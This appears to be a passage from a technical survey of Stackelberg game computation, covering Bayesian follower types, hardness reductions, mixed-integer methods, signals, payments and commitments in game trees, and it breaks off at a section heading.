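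If the game is not zero-sum and both players have too many strategies to list, computing best replies quickly is not enough to find the leader's optimal commitment efficiently. The standard method would need exponentially many linear programs. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which each player chooses a matching in a network, which is a set of links that share no endpoints. The follower wants to choose the same links as the leader, while the leader wants her links to agree with his after a fixed relabelling. Both can find best replies in polynomial time, which would be enough to solve the game if it were zero-sum. But Blum and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the leader's optimal payoff.

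### Competing robotaxi fleets

A single linear program can give the leader's optimal mixture even when both players have enormous strategy sets. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that each have n driverless taxis and compete for the same n riders. The leader assigns each of its cars to a different rider, and then the follower does the same. Each rider takes the closer of the two cars, or the leader's if they are equally close. Each firm wants as many riders as possible, so one firm's gain is the other's loss.

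With 50 riders, the leader has 50! possible assignments, about 3 × 10⁶⁴. But the follower wins a rider if his car is closer than the one she sent to that rider, regardless of where she sent the others. His expected total is therefore a sum over riders that depends only on x(i, j), the probability that she sends car j to rider i. These probabilities work like coverage probabilities, but without the failure that occurs on road networks, because each outcome depends on only one of her cars.

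Let q(i, l) be the probability that the follower's car l is closer to rider i than the leader's car is. This is the sum of x(i, j) over all her cars j that are farther from rider i than car l. The leader's program is to

maximise n − Σᵢ u(i) − Σₗ v(l)

subject to

u(i) + v(l) ≥ q(i, l) for every rider i and follower's car l,

Σⱼ x(i, j) = 1 for every rider i,

Σᵢ x(i, j) = 1 for every leader's car j,

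with no variable below 0.

Any assignment the follower chooses uses each rider and each car once, so adding up the first constraints shows that he expects to win at most Σᵢ u(i) + Σₗ v(l) riders. The duality theorem of linear programming implies that the smallest such limit equals the number he expects to win with his best reply. The program therefore finds the leader's best probabilities while accounting for the follower's reply.

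The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem then guarantees that the probabilities can be written as a mixture of at most n² − 2n + 2 assignments, or 2,402 for 50 riders.

A family of examples from the paper shows how much randomising can matter. All the riders stand at point 0 of a line. The leader's cars are at 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the follower's are at 2, 4, 6 and so on. Whatever fixed assignment she chooses, he can send each rider a car that is closer by one, so she gets no riders. If she gives each car an equal chance of going to each rider, he can't tell which riders will get her distant cars. With 50 riders, she gets 24.5 of them on average. She needs only 50 assignments, because she can fix one and shift every car along by the same random number of riders.

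Caragiannis and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on deterministic commitments (pure strategies). They argue that a firm cannot run a fleet by drawing from millions of possible assignments, because it could not position cars in advance and waiting times would vary too much. Their point about the number of assignments is weak for small fleets, since 2,402 are enough for 50 cars, but positioning and waiting times would remain concerns even with a short list.

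Limiting the leader to a pure strategy makes her problem much harder to solve:

- It is NP-hard to decide whether any fixed assignment keeps even one rider.
- It is NP-hard to find an assignment whose payoff is guaranteed to be within (1/24 − δ)n riders of the best fixed assignment, for any constant δ between 0 and 1/24.
- A polynomial-time algorithm can get within n/2 riders. It computes the optimal mixture, splits it into assignments and picks the one that keeps the most riders.
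- If all the riders and cars are on a line, an algorithm finds the best fixed payoff in a number of steps proportional to n³.

The algorithm with the n/2 guarantee did much better in tests than the guarantee requires. Caragiannis and colleagues drew the positions of riders and cars from records of morning trips in New York. With 50 riders, the algorithm's fixed assignments kept 24.4 riders on average, and the optimal mixture would have kept 26.8. Minimising the total distance to the riders kept 20.0. A quick rule that repeatedly matched the closest remaining car and rider, with a penalty for riders whom the follower could easily win, kept 23.0. With 200 riders, this rule took about 15 milliseconds, while the algorithm based on the optimal mixture took almost 45 seconds and kept about one more rider.

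## Several followers, or one follower of unknown type

So far the leader has known the follower's payoffs exactly, but a police force rarely knows this much about an attacker. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower has one of several types, each with its own payoffs. The leader knows how likely each type is but must commit without knowing which type she faces. The follower knows his own type, sees her mixed strategy and plays his best reply.

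Suppose some of the software vendor's customers are bolder than the rest. Inspecting 10% of the time deters an ordinary customer, but a bold one complies only if she inspects at least 40% of the time. If she inspects often enough to deter both, she loses 0.4 per customer on average. If she inspects only 10% of the time, the bold customers cheat and she loses 9.6 on each of them. Her expected loss per customer at that lower rate is about 0.2 when 1% of customers are bold, so she should let them cheat, but it rises to 1.05 when 10% are bold, so she should deter everyone.

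The leader can compare the options by hand when there are only two follower types, but with many types the main difficulty is deciding which ones to satisfy. In the hardest cases, this decision amounts to choosing the support of her mixed strategy.

Let P(θ) be the probability of type θ, T_θ his set of strategies and b_θ(s, t) his payoff. The leader maximises her average payoff against the types, weighted by P(θ). *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) notes that the usual assumption about ties again ensures that an optimal commitment exists.

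A leader who faces several followers has the same problem as one who faces a single follower of unknown type, if she must use one mixed strategy against all of them and they do not affect each other's payoffs. Each follower corresponds to one type, and the leader's total payoff replaces the average weighted by the types' probabilities. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, study classes of games with several followers that are equivalent to Bayesian games in this way.

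### The support stays moderate

Suppose the leader has decided which reply t_θ she wants from each type. Her best mixture then solves one linear program:

maximise Σ_θ P(θ) Σₛ x(s) a(s, t_θ)

subject to

Σₛ x(s) [b_θ(s, t_θ) − b_θ(s, t′)] ≥ 0 for every type θ and every other strategy t′ in T_θ,

Σₛ x(s) = 1,

x(s) ≥ 0 for every s in S.

The earlier counting argument still works. At a corner, every row in the support after the first needs a tie, and type θ can supply at most |T_θ| − 1 ties. Some optimal commitment therefore uses at most

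1 + Σ_θ (|T_θ| − 1)

rows, and never more than |S|. For ten types with five strategies each, the limit is 41.

The limit this formula gives cannot be lowered. In the earlier game, whose only optimal commitment had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the follower needed three columns, one for accepting and two for objecting to different constraints. Two follower types have the same effect if each can either accept or object to a different one of those constraints, and the limit is again three.

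Gan and An give a higher limit, Σ_θ (|T_θ| + 1) + 1, which is 61 in the example with ten types. They preserve every payoff of every type and the leader's payoff against each type separately, but the leader needs to preserve only the differences between each type's payoffs and her own total payoff. Their limit is therefore always higher by twice the number of types.

A standard conversion, due to John Harsanyi, turns all the types into a single follower whose pure strategies each specify what every type would do. With ten types and five strategies each, this follower has 5¹⁰ pure strategies, or about 9.8 million. Gan and An point out that the one-follower limit may not be useful to the leader in such a game.

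### The replies multiply

Each of those plans is also a possible combination of replies, with its own linear program. Thirty types with five strategies each have about 9 × 10²⁰ combinations, although the leader never needs to mix more than 121 rows to commit optimally.

The number of combinations is manageable if there are few types. The extended version of De Nittis and colleagues' paper (2018) shows that, for their classes of games, the leader's problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of followers is fixed. This holds whether followers break ties in her favour or against her.

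The problem is also manageable if the leader has few rows, because most combinations of replies then cannot occur. With two rows, her mixture is a single number p, and a type with five strategies changes his reply at most four times as p goes from 0 to 1. Thirty such types divide the range into at most 121 intervals, and she can solve a small program on each. The problem becomes hard when there are many rows and many types.

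### An independent set as a support

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Deciding whether a graph has an independent set of K vertices is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to turn this question into a Bayesian game in which the leader has one type and each follower type has two strategies.

The leader has one row for each vertex. The follower can accept, which gives her 1, or refuse, which gives her 0. Her own row matters to her only through his reply. There is a follower type for each vertex and each edge:

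- The type for vertex v accepts if she plays v with probability at least 1/K.
- The type for an edge accepts if she plays its two ends with a combined probability of at most 1/K.

When K is 2, for example, the payoff for accepting can be 1 for every type. A vertex type who refuses then gets 0 if the leader plays his vertex and 2 if she plays any other vertex. An edge type who refuses gets 2 if she plays either endpoint of his edge and 0 otherwise.

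Each edge type has probability 1/(|E| + 1), where |E| is the number of edges. The vertex types share the remaining 1/(|E| + 1) equally.

One example has three vertices in a row, A–B–C, with K = 2. The two edge types have probability 1/3 each, and the three vertex types have probability 1/9 each.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Vertex types that accept | Edge types that accept | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
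| 1, 0, 0 | A | BC | 4/9 |
| 0, 1, 0 | B | none | 1/9 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | none | none | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | A and B | BC | 5/9 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | A | BC | 4/9 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | A and C | AB and BC | 8/9 |

The leader's best commitment is to play each of the two end vertices with probability one half. These vertices form the only independent set of size two. She cannot get more than 8/9, because at most two vertices can have probability one half.

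The same reasoning applies to any graph. At most K vertices can have probability 1/K or more, so at most K vertex types accept. If they do and every edge type accepts too, the leader gets

|E|/(|E| + 1) + K/(|V|(|E| + 1)).

To reach the target, the leader must play exactly K vertices with probability 1/K each. No two of these vertices can share an edge, because that edge's type would see a combined probability of 2/K and refuse. If even one edge type refuses, she loses as much as all the vertex types together could give her. She therefore reaches the target only if the graph has an independent set of size K, which is then her support.

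If an edge also joined A and C, no two vertices would be independent. The target would be 11/12, but the leader could get at most 2/3, for instance by playing A and B with probability 1/2 each.

Once the leader knows the support, each row in it gets probability 1/K. The only hard part is finding which K of the |V| rows to use. In the one-follower game, solving the linear programs also gives the support. Here that is still true for any given combination of replies, but picking the right combination already means finding the independent set.

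### When mixing makes the problem harder, and when easier

The best pure commitment in the same game is easy to find, even though finding the best mixed one is NP-hard. For each row, the leader works out each type's best reply and averages her payoffs over the types. She then picks the row with the highest average. On the three-vertex path, the best row gives her 4/9, half of what the best mixture gives her.

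The situation reverses when the leader has types and the follower does not. Such a leader learns something private before she acts, and she commits in advance to what each of her types will do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe another of Conitzer and Sandholm's reductions, which uses vertex covers. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a graph has one of size K is NP-hard.

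The leader has K equally likely types, and each picks a vertex. The follower can do nothing, which gives the leader 1, or attack an edge, which gives the leader 0. He attacks if some edge has no endpoint among the K chosen vertices. If each type must play a pure strategy, the leader can prevent an attack only by choosing a vertex cover of size K.

If the leader's types may mix, the follower cares only about the overall probability that she plays one of an edge's ends, and solving one linear program for each of his strategies finds the optimum. Suppose all four vertices of a graph are joined to one another and K is 2. Any two vertices miss the edge between the other two, so pure strategies give her 0. If both types mix evenly over all four vertices, they protect each edge with probability one half, the same as if one of the two types always played an end of that edge, and she gets 1.

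Mixing can make the leader's problem harder or easier. It is harder when the follower has several possible types, because a mixture can satisfy many combinations of types that no single row could, and the leader must search among them. It is easier when the types are the leader's own, because she can adjust probabilities continuously instead of making an all-or-nothing choice of vertices.

### Three players who commit in turn

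A third player can make the problem NP-hard even if everyone's payoffs are known. In a third reduction by Conitzer and Sandholm, the leader commits to a mixture, the second player sees it and commits to his own, and the third player replies to both. The first two players have identical payoffs, so the difficulty does not come from conflict between them.

The reduction is from the problem of deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover containing exactly half its vertices. The leader and the second player each choose a vertex. They want the third player to choose a safe action, but he can instead bet on a vertex that neither of them plays, or on an edge that the leader leaves uncovered. To deter him, the pair must play each vertex with probability at least 2/|V|, and the leader alone must play an endpoint of each edge with at least that probability.

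If the leader plays v with probability x(v) and the second player with probability y(v), at least one of them plays it with probability

x(v) + y(v) − x(v)y(v).

These numbers must sum to at least 2 over all the vertices. The first two terms sum to exactly 2, so the product x(v)y(v) must be 0 everywhere. The players therefore never use the same vertex, and each vertex is played by one of them with probability exactly 2/|V|. The leader's support contains half the vertices and must cover every edge.

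On a path of four vertices, A–B–C–D, the leader can mix B and C evenly while her partner mixes A and D evenly. If they swapped roles, she would leave the edge between B and C uncovered, and the third player would exploit it.

A linear program cannot handle the product x(v)y(v), because both factors are unknown.

Letting the followers move simultaneously does not make the leader's problem easier. The followers then play a game among themselves, and if the leader can assume they will play the Nash equilibrium that is best for her, she has to find that equilibrium. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this is NP-hard with three players, even if the leader has only one action and so cannot randomise.

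### One program with switches

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced an exact algorithm for Bayesian games called DOBSS. It replaces the long list of linear programs with a single mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, give a slightly simpler version. It has a switch z(θ, t) for each type and strategy, equal to 1 if the type plays that strategy and 0 if not. The variable q(θ, s, t) is the probability that the leader plays s and type θ replies with t:

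maximise Σ_θ P(θ) Σₛ Σₜ q(θ, s, t) a(s, t)

subject to

Σₜ z(θ, t) = 1 for every θ,

q(θ, s, t) ≤ z(θ, t) for every θ, s and t,

Σₜ q(θ, s, t) = x(s) for every θ and s,

Σₛ q(θ, s, t) [b_θ(s, t) − b_θ(s, t′)] ≥ 0 for every θ, t and t′,

Σₛ x(s) = 1,

with every z equal to 0 or 1 and no variable below 0.

The first constraint gives each type one reply. The second rules out all the other replies, and the third makes every type face the same mixture x. The fourth ensures that each type's chosen reply is a best reply. Once all the switches are set, the problem reduces to the linear program for that combination of replies.

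For ten types with five strategies each and a leader with 50 rows, the program has 50 switches and 2,550 other variables. The alternative is to solve 9.8 million separate linear programs. The solver may still need exponential time in the worst case, but it can usually rule out large groups of combinations. It first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the leader's payoff. Then it fixes some of the switches and solves again, dropping any branch whose bound is no higher than the payoff from the best commitment found so far.

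A small example shows the gap between the first bound and the true optimum. The leader plays Top or Bottom, and gets 1 if the follower accepts and 0 if he refuses. The follower is one of two equally likely types. One accepts if the probability of Top is at least 3/4, the other if it is at most 1/4. No mixed strategy satisfies both conditions, so the leader's best expected payoff is 1/2. With fractional switches, the program gives a bound of 2/3.

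It reaches this figure with an even mixture of Top and Bottom. The first type "accepts" whenever she plays Top and a third of the time when she plays Bottom, so Top makes up exactly 3/4 of the cases he accepts. The second type does the reverse, so each type accepts two thirds of the time. A real follower cannot do this, because he does not see which row she has drawn.

With only one type, the switches can be fractional without changing the optimum. The program is then equivalent to the single linear program for one follower.

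Letchford and colleagues report that DOBSS is much faster than converting the game to a single follower and solving the linear programs. DOBSS became the basis of the scheduling software at Los Angeles airport.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

If the exact optimum is too hard to compute, a leader might settle for a commitment that is nearly as good. Such a commitment is often easy to find in the independent-set game. When K is at most half the number of vertices, mixing all the rows evenly satisfies every edge type and gives her at least |E|/(|E| + 1), which is close to the maximum of 1 if there are many edges.

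Letchford and colleagues removed the edge types to build games without such an easy solution. The follower has one type for each vertex, all equally likely, and the leader again gets 1 when the follower accepts. The type for v accepts only if she plays v with high enough probability and almost never plays v's neighbours. Two neighbouring types can never both accept, so the vertices whose types accept form an independent set, and her expected payoff is the size of that set divided by the total number of vertices. On the three-vertex path, she gets 2/3 by mixing evenly between the two ends and 1/3 by playing only one end.

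Approximating the leader's optimal payoff in these games means approximating the size of the largest independent set in a graph. Letchford and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader a fraction 1/τ^(1−ε) of her optimal payoff, where τ is the number of follower types and ε is any positive constant. This holds even when the follower has only two strategies.

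If none of the leader's payoffs is negative, a simple method guarantees her at least 1/τ of the optimal payoff. For each of the τ types, she finds the best commitment as if she were certain to face that type. She then calculates what each commitment would earn against the real mix of types and chooses the best. This works because her optimal payoff is a sum of τ parts, one from each type, so at least one part is 1/τ of the total or more. The commitment designed for that type earns at least as much from him alone.

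The leader can do as badly as this guarantee allows. In a graph with 100 vertices and no edges, an even mixture makes every type accept and gives the leader 1, but a commitment designed for one type may play only his vertex, which gives her 0.01. The hardness result means that no fast method can do substantially better than the guarantee in every game, though many games are much easier than these.

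A leader who does not know the probabilities of the types might want to maximise her payoff against the worst type. Letchford and colleagues showed that she then has no guarantee at all. They start from a logical formula with n variables, whose clauses each contain three literals, each a variable or its negation. The question, known as 3-SAT, is whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one literal in every clause true.

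The leader has two rows for each of the n variables, one for "true" and one for "false". Each variable has a follower type that gives her 0 if the total probability on that variable's two rows exceeds 1/n. The probabilities add up to 1, so to avoid this she must put exactly 1/n on each pair. Each clause has a type that gives her 0 unless at least one of the clause's three literals has probability 1/n, so that variable's other row must have probability 0. If she avoids 0 from every type, her support gives a satisfying assignment.

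If one exists, she gets 1 against every type; otherwise, some type always gives her 0. An algorithm that guaranteed her any fixed fraction of the optimum, however small, would therefore solve 3-SAT.

### Private signals

Conitzer and Korzhyk found that the several-follower problem becomes tractable if the leader can send each follower a private recommendation. She commits to a joint distribution over everyone's actions, draws one combination, plays her own action and tells each follower only his. Each follower must be willing to follow his recommendation, given what he can infer from it about the others' actions.

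The unknowns are the probabilities of whole combinations of strategies, so the products that appeared in the vertex-cover game disappear. A single linear program finds the optimum in time polynomial in the size of the table. But the table grows quickly with the number of players, and four players with ten strategies each have 10,000 combinations.

In their example, the manager of a wildlife refuge is the leader, and the followers are a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. The lion can go to either place or hide, and the photographer can go to either place or stay at home.

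- The manager gets 2 for meeting the lion, 1 if he is in the other open place and 0 if he hides.
- The lion gets 1 if he meets nobody and 0 otherwise.
- The photographer gets 2 for meeting the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for a wasted trip.

Without signals, the manager can get at most 1/2. If she visits both places with positive probability, the lion is safe only in hiding. If she always goes to A, the lion can go to B, but no more than half the time, because otherwise the photographer would go to B too.

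With signals, she gets 1. She tosses a coin to choose between A and B, tells the lion to go to the other place, and tells the photographer to stay at home. The lion never meets anyone. The photographer knows that the lion is at A or B but not which, so a trip to either is worth 2 × ½ = 1, no more than staying at home.

Conitzer and Korzhyk computed optimal solutions for games with ten strategies per player to see how often signals matter. In randomly generated games, the recommendations revealed something about the other players' actions in 84% of three-player games and 98% of four-player games. In some other classes, such as majority voting games, they never did.

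Signals also explain the 2/3 in the game with Top and Bottom. If the two types are separate followers, the leader can achieve 2/3 by recommending acceptance to each in the cases the program describes. A program with fractional switches is therefore enough to find her optimum against many followers who do not affect one another, and its size grows linearly with their number.

Private signals help the leader because they let her give different information to different followers. She cannot do this with a single follower whose type she does not know, because both types would draw the same conclusion about Top from any message. At most one of them would accept, so she still gets 1/2.

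### Payments

A leader can also influence followers by promising to pay them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that combine a mixture with payments for particular outcomes. In a two-player example, the leader needs both. Her payoff comes first in each cell:

| Follower's strategy | Payoffs if she plays Top | Payoffs if she plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
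| **Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader gets a positive payoff only when she plays Bottom and the follower plays Left. Without payments, he plays Left only if she always plays Top. If she always plays Bottom, she has to pay him 2 to play Left instead of Middle, which leaves her with a net payoff of 0.

Suppose the leader plays Top with probability p and pays the follower m on average when he plays Left. For him to choose Left, m must be at least 1 − p to match Right and at least 2 − 4p to match Middle. Her payoff is then 2 − 3p − m, which reaches its maximum of 1/3 at p = 1/3 and m = 2/3.

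The leader again finds the optimum by solving one linear program for each follower strategy, with the average payment as an extra variable. At a corner of the feasible region, a positive payment takes the place of one row in the leader's mixture, so a leader who pays needs at most |T| − 1 rows, which is two in the example.

With payments alone, finding the optimum is still NP-hard for three players, whether they commit in turn or the followers move simultaneously. When the follower has types, payments can also make an easy problem hard. A leader with only one action has nothing to choose without payments, but with them her problem includes that of a shop pricing several items for a customer who wants only one of them and whose valuations the shop doesn't know. This problem has no polynomial-time algorithm under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Adding signals doesn't help,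 because a leader with one action has nothing to reveal.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that when the followers' payoffs are known and the leader can combine payments with private signals, a single linear program finds the optimal commitment for any number of followers. It extends Conitzer and Korzhyk's program by adding a payment for each recommendation a follower obeys.

### One ambiguous commitment for many followers

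A leader who must make the same commitment to every follower may gain by leaving it partly unspecified. In *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games* (Collina, Derr and Roth, 2024), the leader commits to a set of mixed strategies without saying how she will choose among them. Each follower then maximises his worst-case payoff over that set.

In one of their examples, two followers can each take a gamble or a safe payoff of 1, and the leader pays them whatever they win:

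| | First follower's gamble | Second follower's gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 100 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 100 |

If the leader announces any single mixture, at least one follower gambles, and she loses at least 100 on average. If she announces only that she will play one of the two rows, neither gamble guarantees anything, so both followers take the safe payoff and she loses 2. Collina and colleagues can make the advantage of the vaguer announcement as large as they like by replacing 100 with a larger number.

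The leader gains nothing by announcing a set of mixed strategies instead of a single one if she faces a single follower who can mix. By the minimax theorem, any set she announces contains a mixed strategy to which the follower's best reply is the strategy that maximizes his worst-case payoff. She could have announced that mixed strategy alone and done at least as well.

With two followers, the mixtures that deter them may differ. In the example, Row 2 deters the first and Row 1 deters the second, and the ambiguous commitment makes each follower fear the row that is bad for him. A leader who could commit separately to each follower would also lose only 2. Collina and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games a shared ambiguous commitment never beats separate ones.

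In other games, a shared ambiguous commitment can give the leader more than separate commitments. Suppose the followers' payoffs stay the same, but the leader gets 1 if the first follower plays safe and she plays Row 1, or if the second plays safe and she plays Row 2. With separate commitments, she must play Row 2 at least 99% of the time to keep the first follower from gambling, so she gets only 0.01 from him, and likewise from the second. With a shared ambiguous commitment, both play safe and she gets 1 whichever row she uses.

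These gains depend heavily on the followers' caution. If both followers in the first example treated the two rows as equally likely, each would value his gamble at 50 and take it, and the leader would lose 100 again. Collina and colleagues cite experiments in which people facing ambiguity acted to limit their worst outcome, but an attacker who estimates probabilities from past patrols may not do the same. The leader also has to keep her choice within the set unpredictable, and Collina and colleagues suggest leaving that choice to a trusted third party.

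Optimal ambiguous commitments can be complicated because the best set may be bounded by mixed strategies instead of pure ones. If the leader has two rows, the set is an interval of probabilities, and Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal interval in time polynomial in the numbers of followers and follower strategies. They prove by a reduction from vertex cover that the general problem, in which the number of rows can grow with the number of followers, is NP-hard.

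## Games with more than one move

In a game of several moves, the leader must decide in advance what she will do in every situation that might arise, including situations that her commitment will prevent. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. At each branching point, either a player chooses a branch or chance picks one with known probabilities, and every path leads to an end point with a payoff for each player. If a player cannot tell some of her decision points apart, for instance because she has not seen her opponent's last move, those points form an information set, and she must act the same way at all of them.

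### Plans and behaviour strategies

In these games, a pure strategy is a complete plan, with one move for each of the player's information sets. In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel describes a tree in which the opponent first picks one of ℓ branches, and the player then has a separate two-way decision on each branch. She has 2^ℓ plans, or 1,024 if there are ten branches. Even a simplified poker game with 13 information sets has 8,192 plans.

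A behaviour strategy randomises separately at each decision. With ten two-way decisions, it consists of ten probabilities. If all of them lie strictly between 0 and 1, each of the 1,024 plans has a positive probability, which is the product of ten numbers. A short description can therefore specify a mixture with very large support.

That support may also be far larger than necessary. Suppose there are three branches, and the leader wants to go left with probability 0.2 on the first, 0.5 on the second and 0.9 on the third. Three independent draws put all eight plans in the support. She can instead draw one number u between 0 and 1 and use it for all three decisions:

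| u | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | left | left | left | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | right | left | left | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | right | right | left | 0.4 |
| 0.9 to 1 | right | right | right | 0.1 |

Play reaches only one of the branches, so the correlation between her decisions makes no difference to either player. With ten branches, this method needs at most 11 plans instead of 1,024. Carathéodory's theorem gives a similar limit for any tree, since it shows that one more plan than the number of end points is always enough to reproduce a mixture's effect.

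### Perfect recall

A player has perfect recall if she never forgets what she knew or did earlier. In von Stengel's version, all decision points in any one of her information sets follow the same sequence of her own earlier moves. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent under perfect recall. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that every mixed strategy then has a behaviour strategy that gives the same probability distribution over end points, whatever the other players do.

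The theorem fails for a player who goes left or right twice and forgets her first move before making the second. She can mix the plans "left, left" and "right, right" evenly. A behaviour strategy draws the two moves independently, so one that can produce either of these paths can also produce "left, right". A team whose members cannot communicate during play has the same problem and may have to agree on a mixture of complete plans beforehand.

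Behaviour strategies have a drawback for computation. The probabilities multiply along a path, so expected payoffs are not linear in them. Von Stengel avoids this by using one variable for each sequence of the player's own moves. If she can play R and later U or V, the variables satisfy

x(R) = x(RU) + x(RV),

and she recovers the probability of U by dividing x(RU) by x(R). In a zero-sum game with perfect recall, a single linear program whose size is proportional to the tree then gives the leader's optimal commitment.

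In other games, this method still gives one linear program for each of the follower's plans. But he may have exponentially many plans too.

### A tree where she must randomise at every turn

Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, describes a game in which the follower and the leader take turns to stop or continue. This is the version with three turns each:

| Turn | Who decides | Leader's payoff if he or she stops | Follower's payoff |
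|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follower | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 | Leader | 4/16 | 1 |
| 3 | Follower | 0 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Leader | 3/16 | 1 |
| 5 | Follower | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | Leader | 2/16 | 1 |
| – | Nobody stops | 1 | 0 |

The leader does best if nobody stops, but the follower then gets nothing, so he continues only if she is likely enough to stop later. Her best commitment is to stop with probability 1/4 at her first turn, 1/3 at her second and 1/2 at her third. The follower is then indifferent between stopping and continuing at each of his turns, and he continues. The game ends at each of the leader's three turns with probability 1/4 and reaches the final outcome, where nobody stops, with probability 1/4. Her expected payoff is about 0.39.

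She could also keep him in the game by never stopping at turn 4 and stopping more often at turn 6. This would lower her payoff slightly, because stopping at turn 6 gives her 2/16 instead of 3/16.

The behaviour strategy puts all eight of her plans in the support, but four are enough, one for each turn at which she might stop and one for never stopping. She cannot use fewer, because each plan leads to only one of the four outcomes. If each player has ten turns, the behaviour strategy is a list of ten probabilities. Its support contains 1,024 plans, but the smallest equivalent support contains only 11. If plans that differ only at unreachable decisions are counted as the same, the follower also has 11 plans, so the smallest support equals the general limit of min(|S|, |T|).

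### Threats that she never carries out

A leader can also gain from randomising at a decision that play never reaches. Suppose a smuggler, who is the follower, can stay at home, which gives the customs officer 4 and him 0. If he brings goods in, he hides them in warehouse A or B. The officer does not see which one he uses, and the payoffs are:

| | Hide in A | Hide in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Search A** | 0, −6 | 0, 2 |
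| **Search B** | 0, 2 | 0, −6 |
| **Do nothing** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Once the goods are in, the leader is better off doing nothing, so if she cannot commit, the follower brings them in and she gets 1. If she commits to searching A, he hides the goods in B and she gets 0.

Suppose she commits to searching each warehouse half the time. Hiding in either one then gives him ½ × (−6) + ½ × 2 = −2, so he stays at home and she gets 4. She would also get 4 by searching each warehouse only a quarter of the time and otherwise doing nothing, although he would then be indifferent between hiding and staying at home.

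Unlike the software vendor, the customs officer loses nothing from her searches, because the smuggler never gives her a reason to make them. She can therefore commit to whatever behaviour is worst for him, even if carrying it out would hurt her. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) uses this idea to simplify the leader's problem by having her commit to keeping the follower's payoff as low as possible in any part of the game tree that she wants him to avoid.

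The threat must be random here only because she cannot see where the goods are. If she could, she would commit to searching whichever warehouse he had used. In a tree where the players take turns and see every earlier move, the leader never needs randomness to make the harshest threat, and she can find that threat by working backwards from the end points.

### Signals during play

A correlated commitment specifies both the leader's moves and the signals she sends the follower. Conitzer and Korzhyk proved that signals don't help the leader in a table game with a single follower whose payoffs she knows. They can help in a tree, because she can wait until the follower has made one decision before sending him information about the next.

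*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the follower can either end the game at once and collect 2, or continue and choose between two branches. The leader can make the left branch worth 2 to her and 1 to him, and the right branch worth 1 to her and 3 to him. Without signals she gets 1, because he will not continue if he expects to end up on the left.

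If the leader can send signals, she waits until the follower has continued and then tosses a coin to decide which branch to recommend. Before the toss, his expected payoff is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which is as much as he gets by ending the game, so he continues and she gets 1.5 on average. When she recommends the left branch, she also commits to limiting his payoff to 1 on the right, so he gains nothing by disobeying.

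### How hard the optimum is to find

The table covers two-player games in tree form. It combines the results of Bošanský and colleagues with those in Letchford's thesis, which extends a 2010 paper by Letchford and Conitzer. A dash marks a case that neither work settles.

| Game | Pure commitment | Behaviour strategy | Correlated commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players take turns, no chance | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
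| Players take turns, chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, no chance | – | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves and chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| More general hidden information | NP-hard | NP-hard | – |

The number of players also affects how hard the problem is. When players take turns and there are no chance moves, finding the best pure commitment takes polynomial time with any number of players, but finding the best behaviour strategy is NP-hard with three players.

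In some games, several paths lead to the same position, and the leader must act the same way there whichever path was taken. Finding the leader's best behaviour strategy is then NP-hard, even in two-player, turn-based games without chance events. Bošanský and colleagues withdrew an earlier proof that computing correlated commitments in such games is hard, and they list that case as open.

### Why turns without chance are easy

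Letchford's algorithm for behaviour strategies works from the end points back to the root. At each decision point it records which pairs of payoffs the leader can bring about from there on:

1. At an end point, there is only one pair.
2. At a leader's decision, she can choose any pair from any branch, or mix pairs from different branches.
3. At a follower's decision, the algorithm removes every pair that gives him less than he could get on another branch, even if she treated him as harshly as possible there.
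4. At the root, the leader picks the pair that is best for her, and the algorithm traces it back down the tree to find her probabilities.

Suppose the follower moves first. He can stop, which gives him 2 and the leader 0, or let the leader choose between (5, 0) and (1, 3), where her payoff is listed first. If she commits to choosing (5, 0) with probability p, he expects 3(1 − p) from letting her choose, so he does so only if p is at most 1/3. At p = 1/3 she expects 7/3, whereas her best pure commitment gives her 1.

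The pairs are points in a plane, and the leader needs only points on the upper edge of the region she can reach. Each such point lies on a segment between two other points, so she never needs to mix more than two moves at any decision, however many she has. The number of segments to store grows at most with the square of the number of end points, and the running time is proportional to this square times the number of decision points.

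### Why chance moves make it hard

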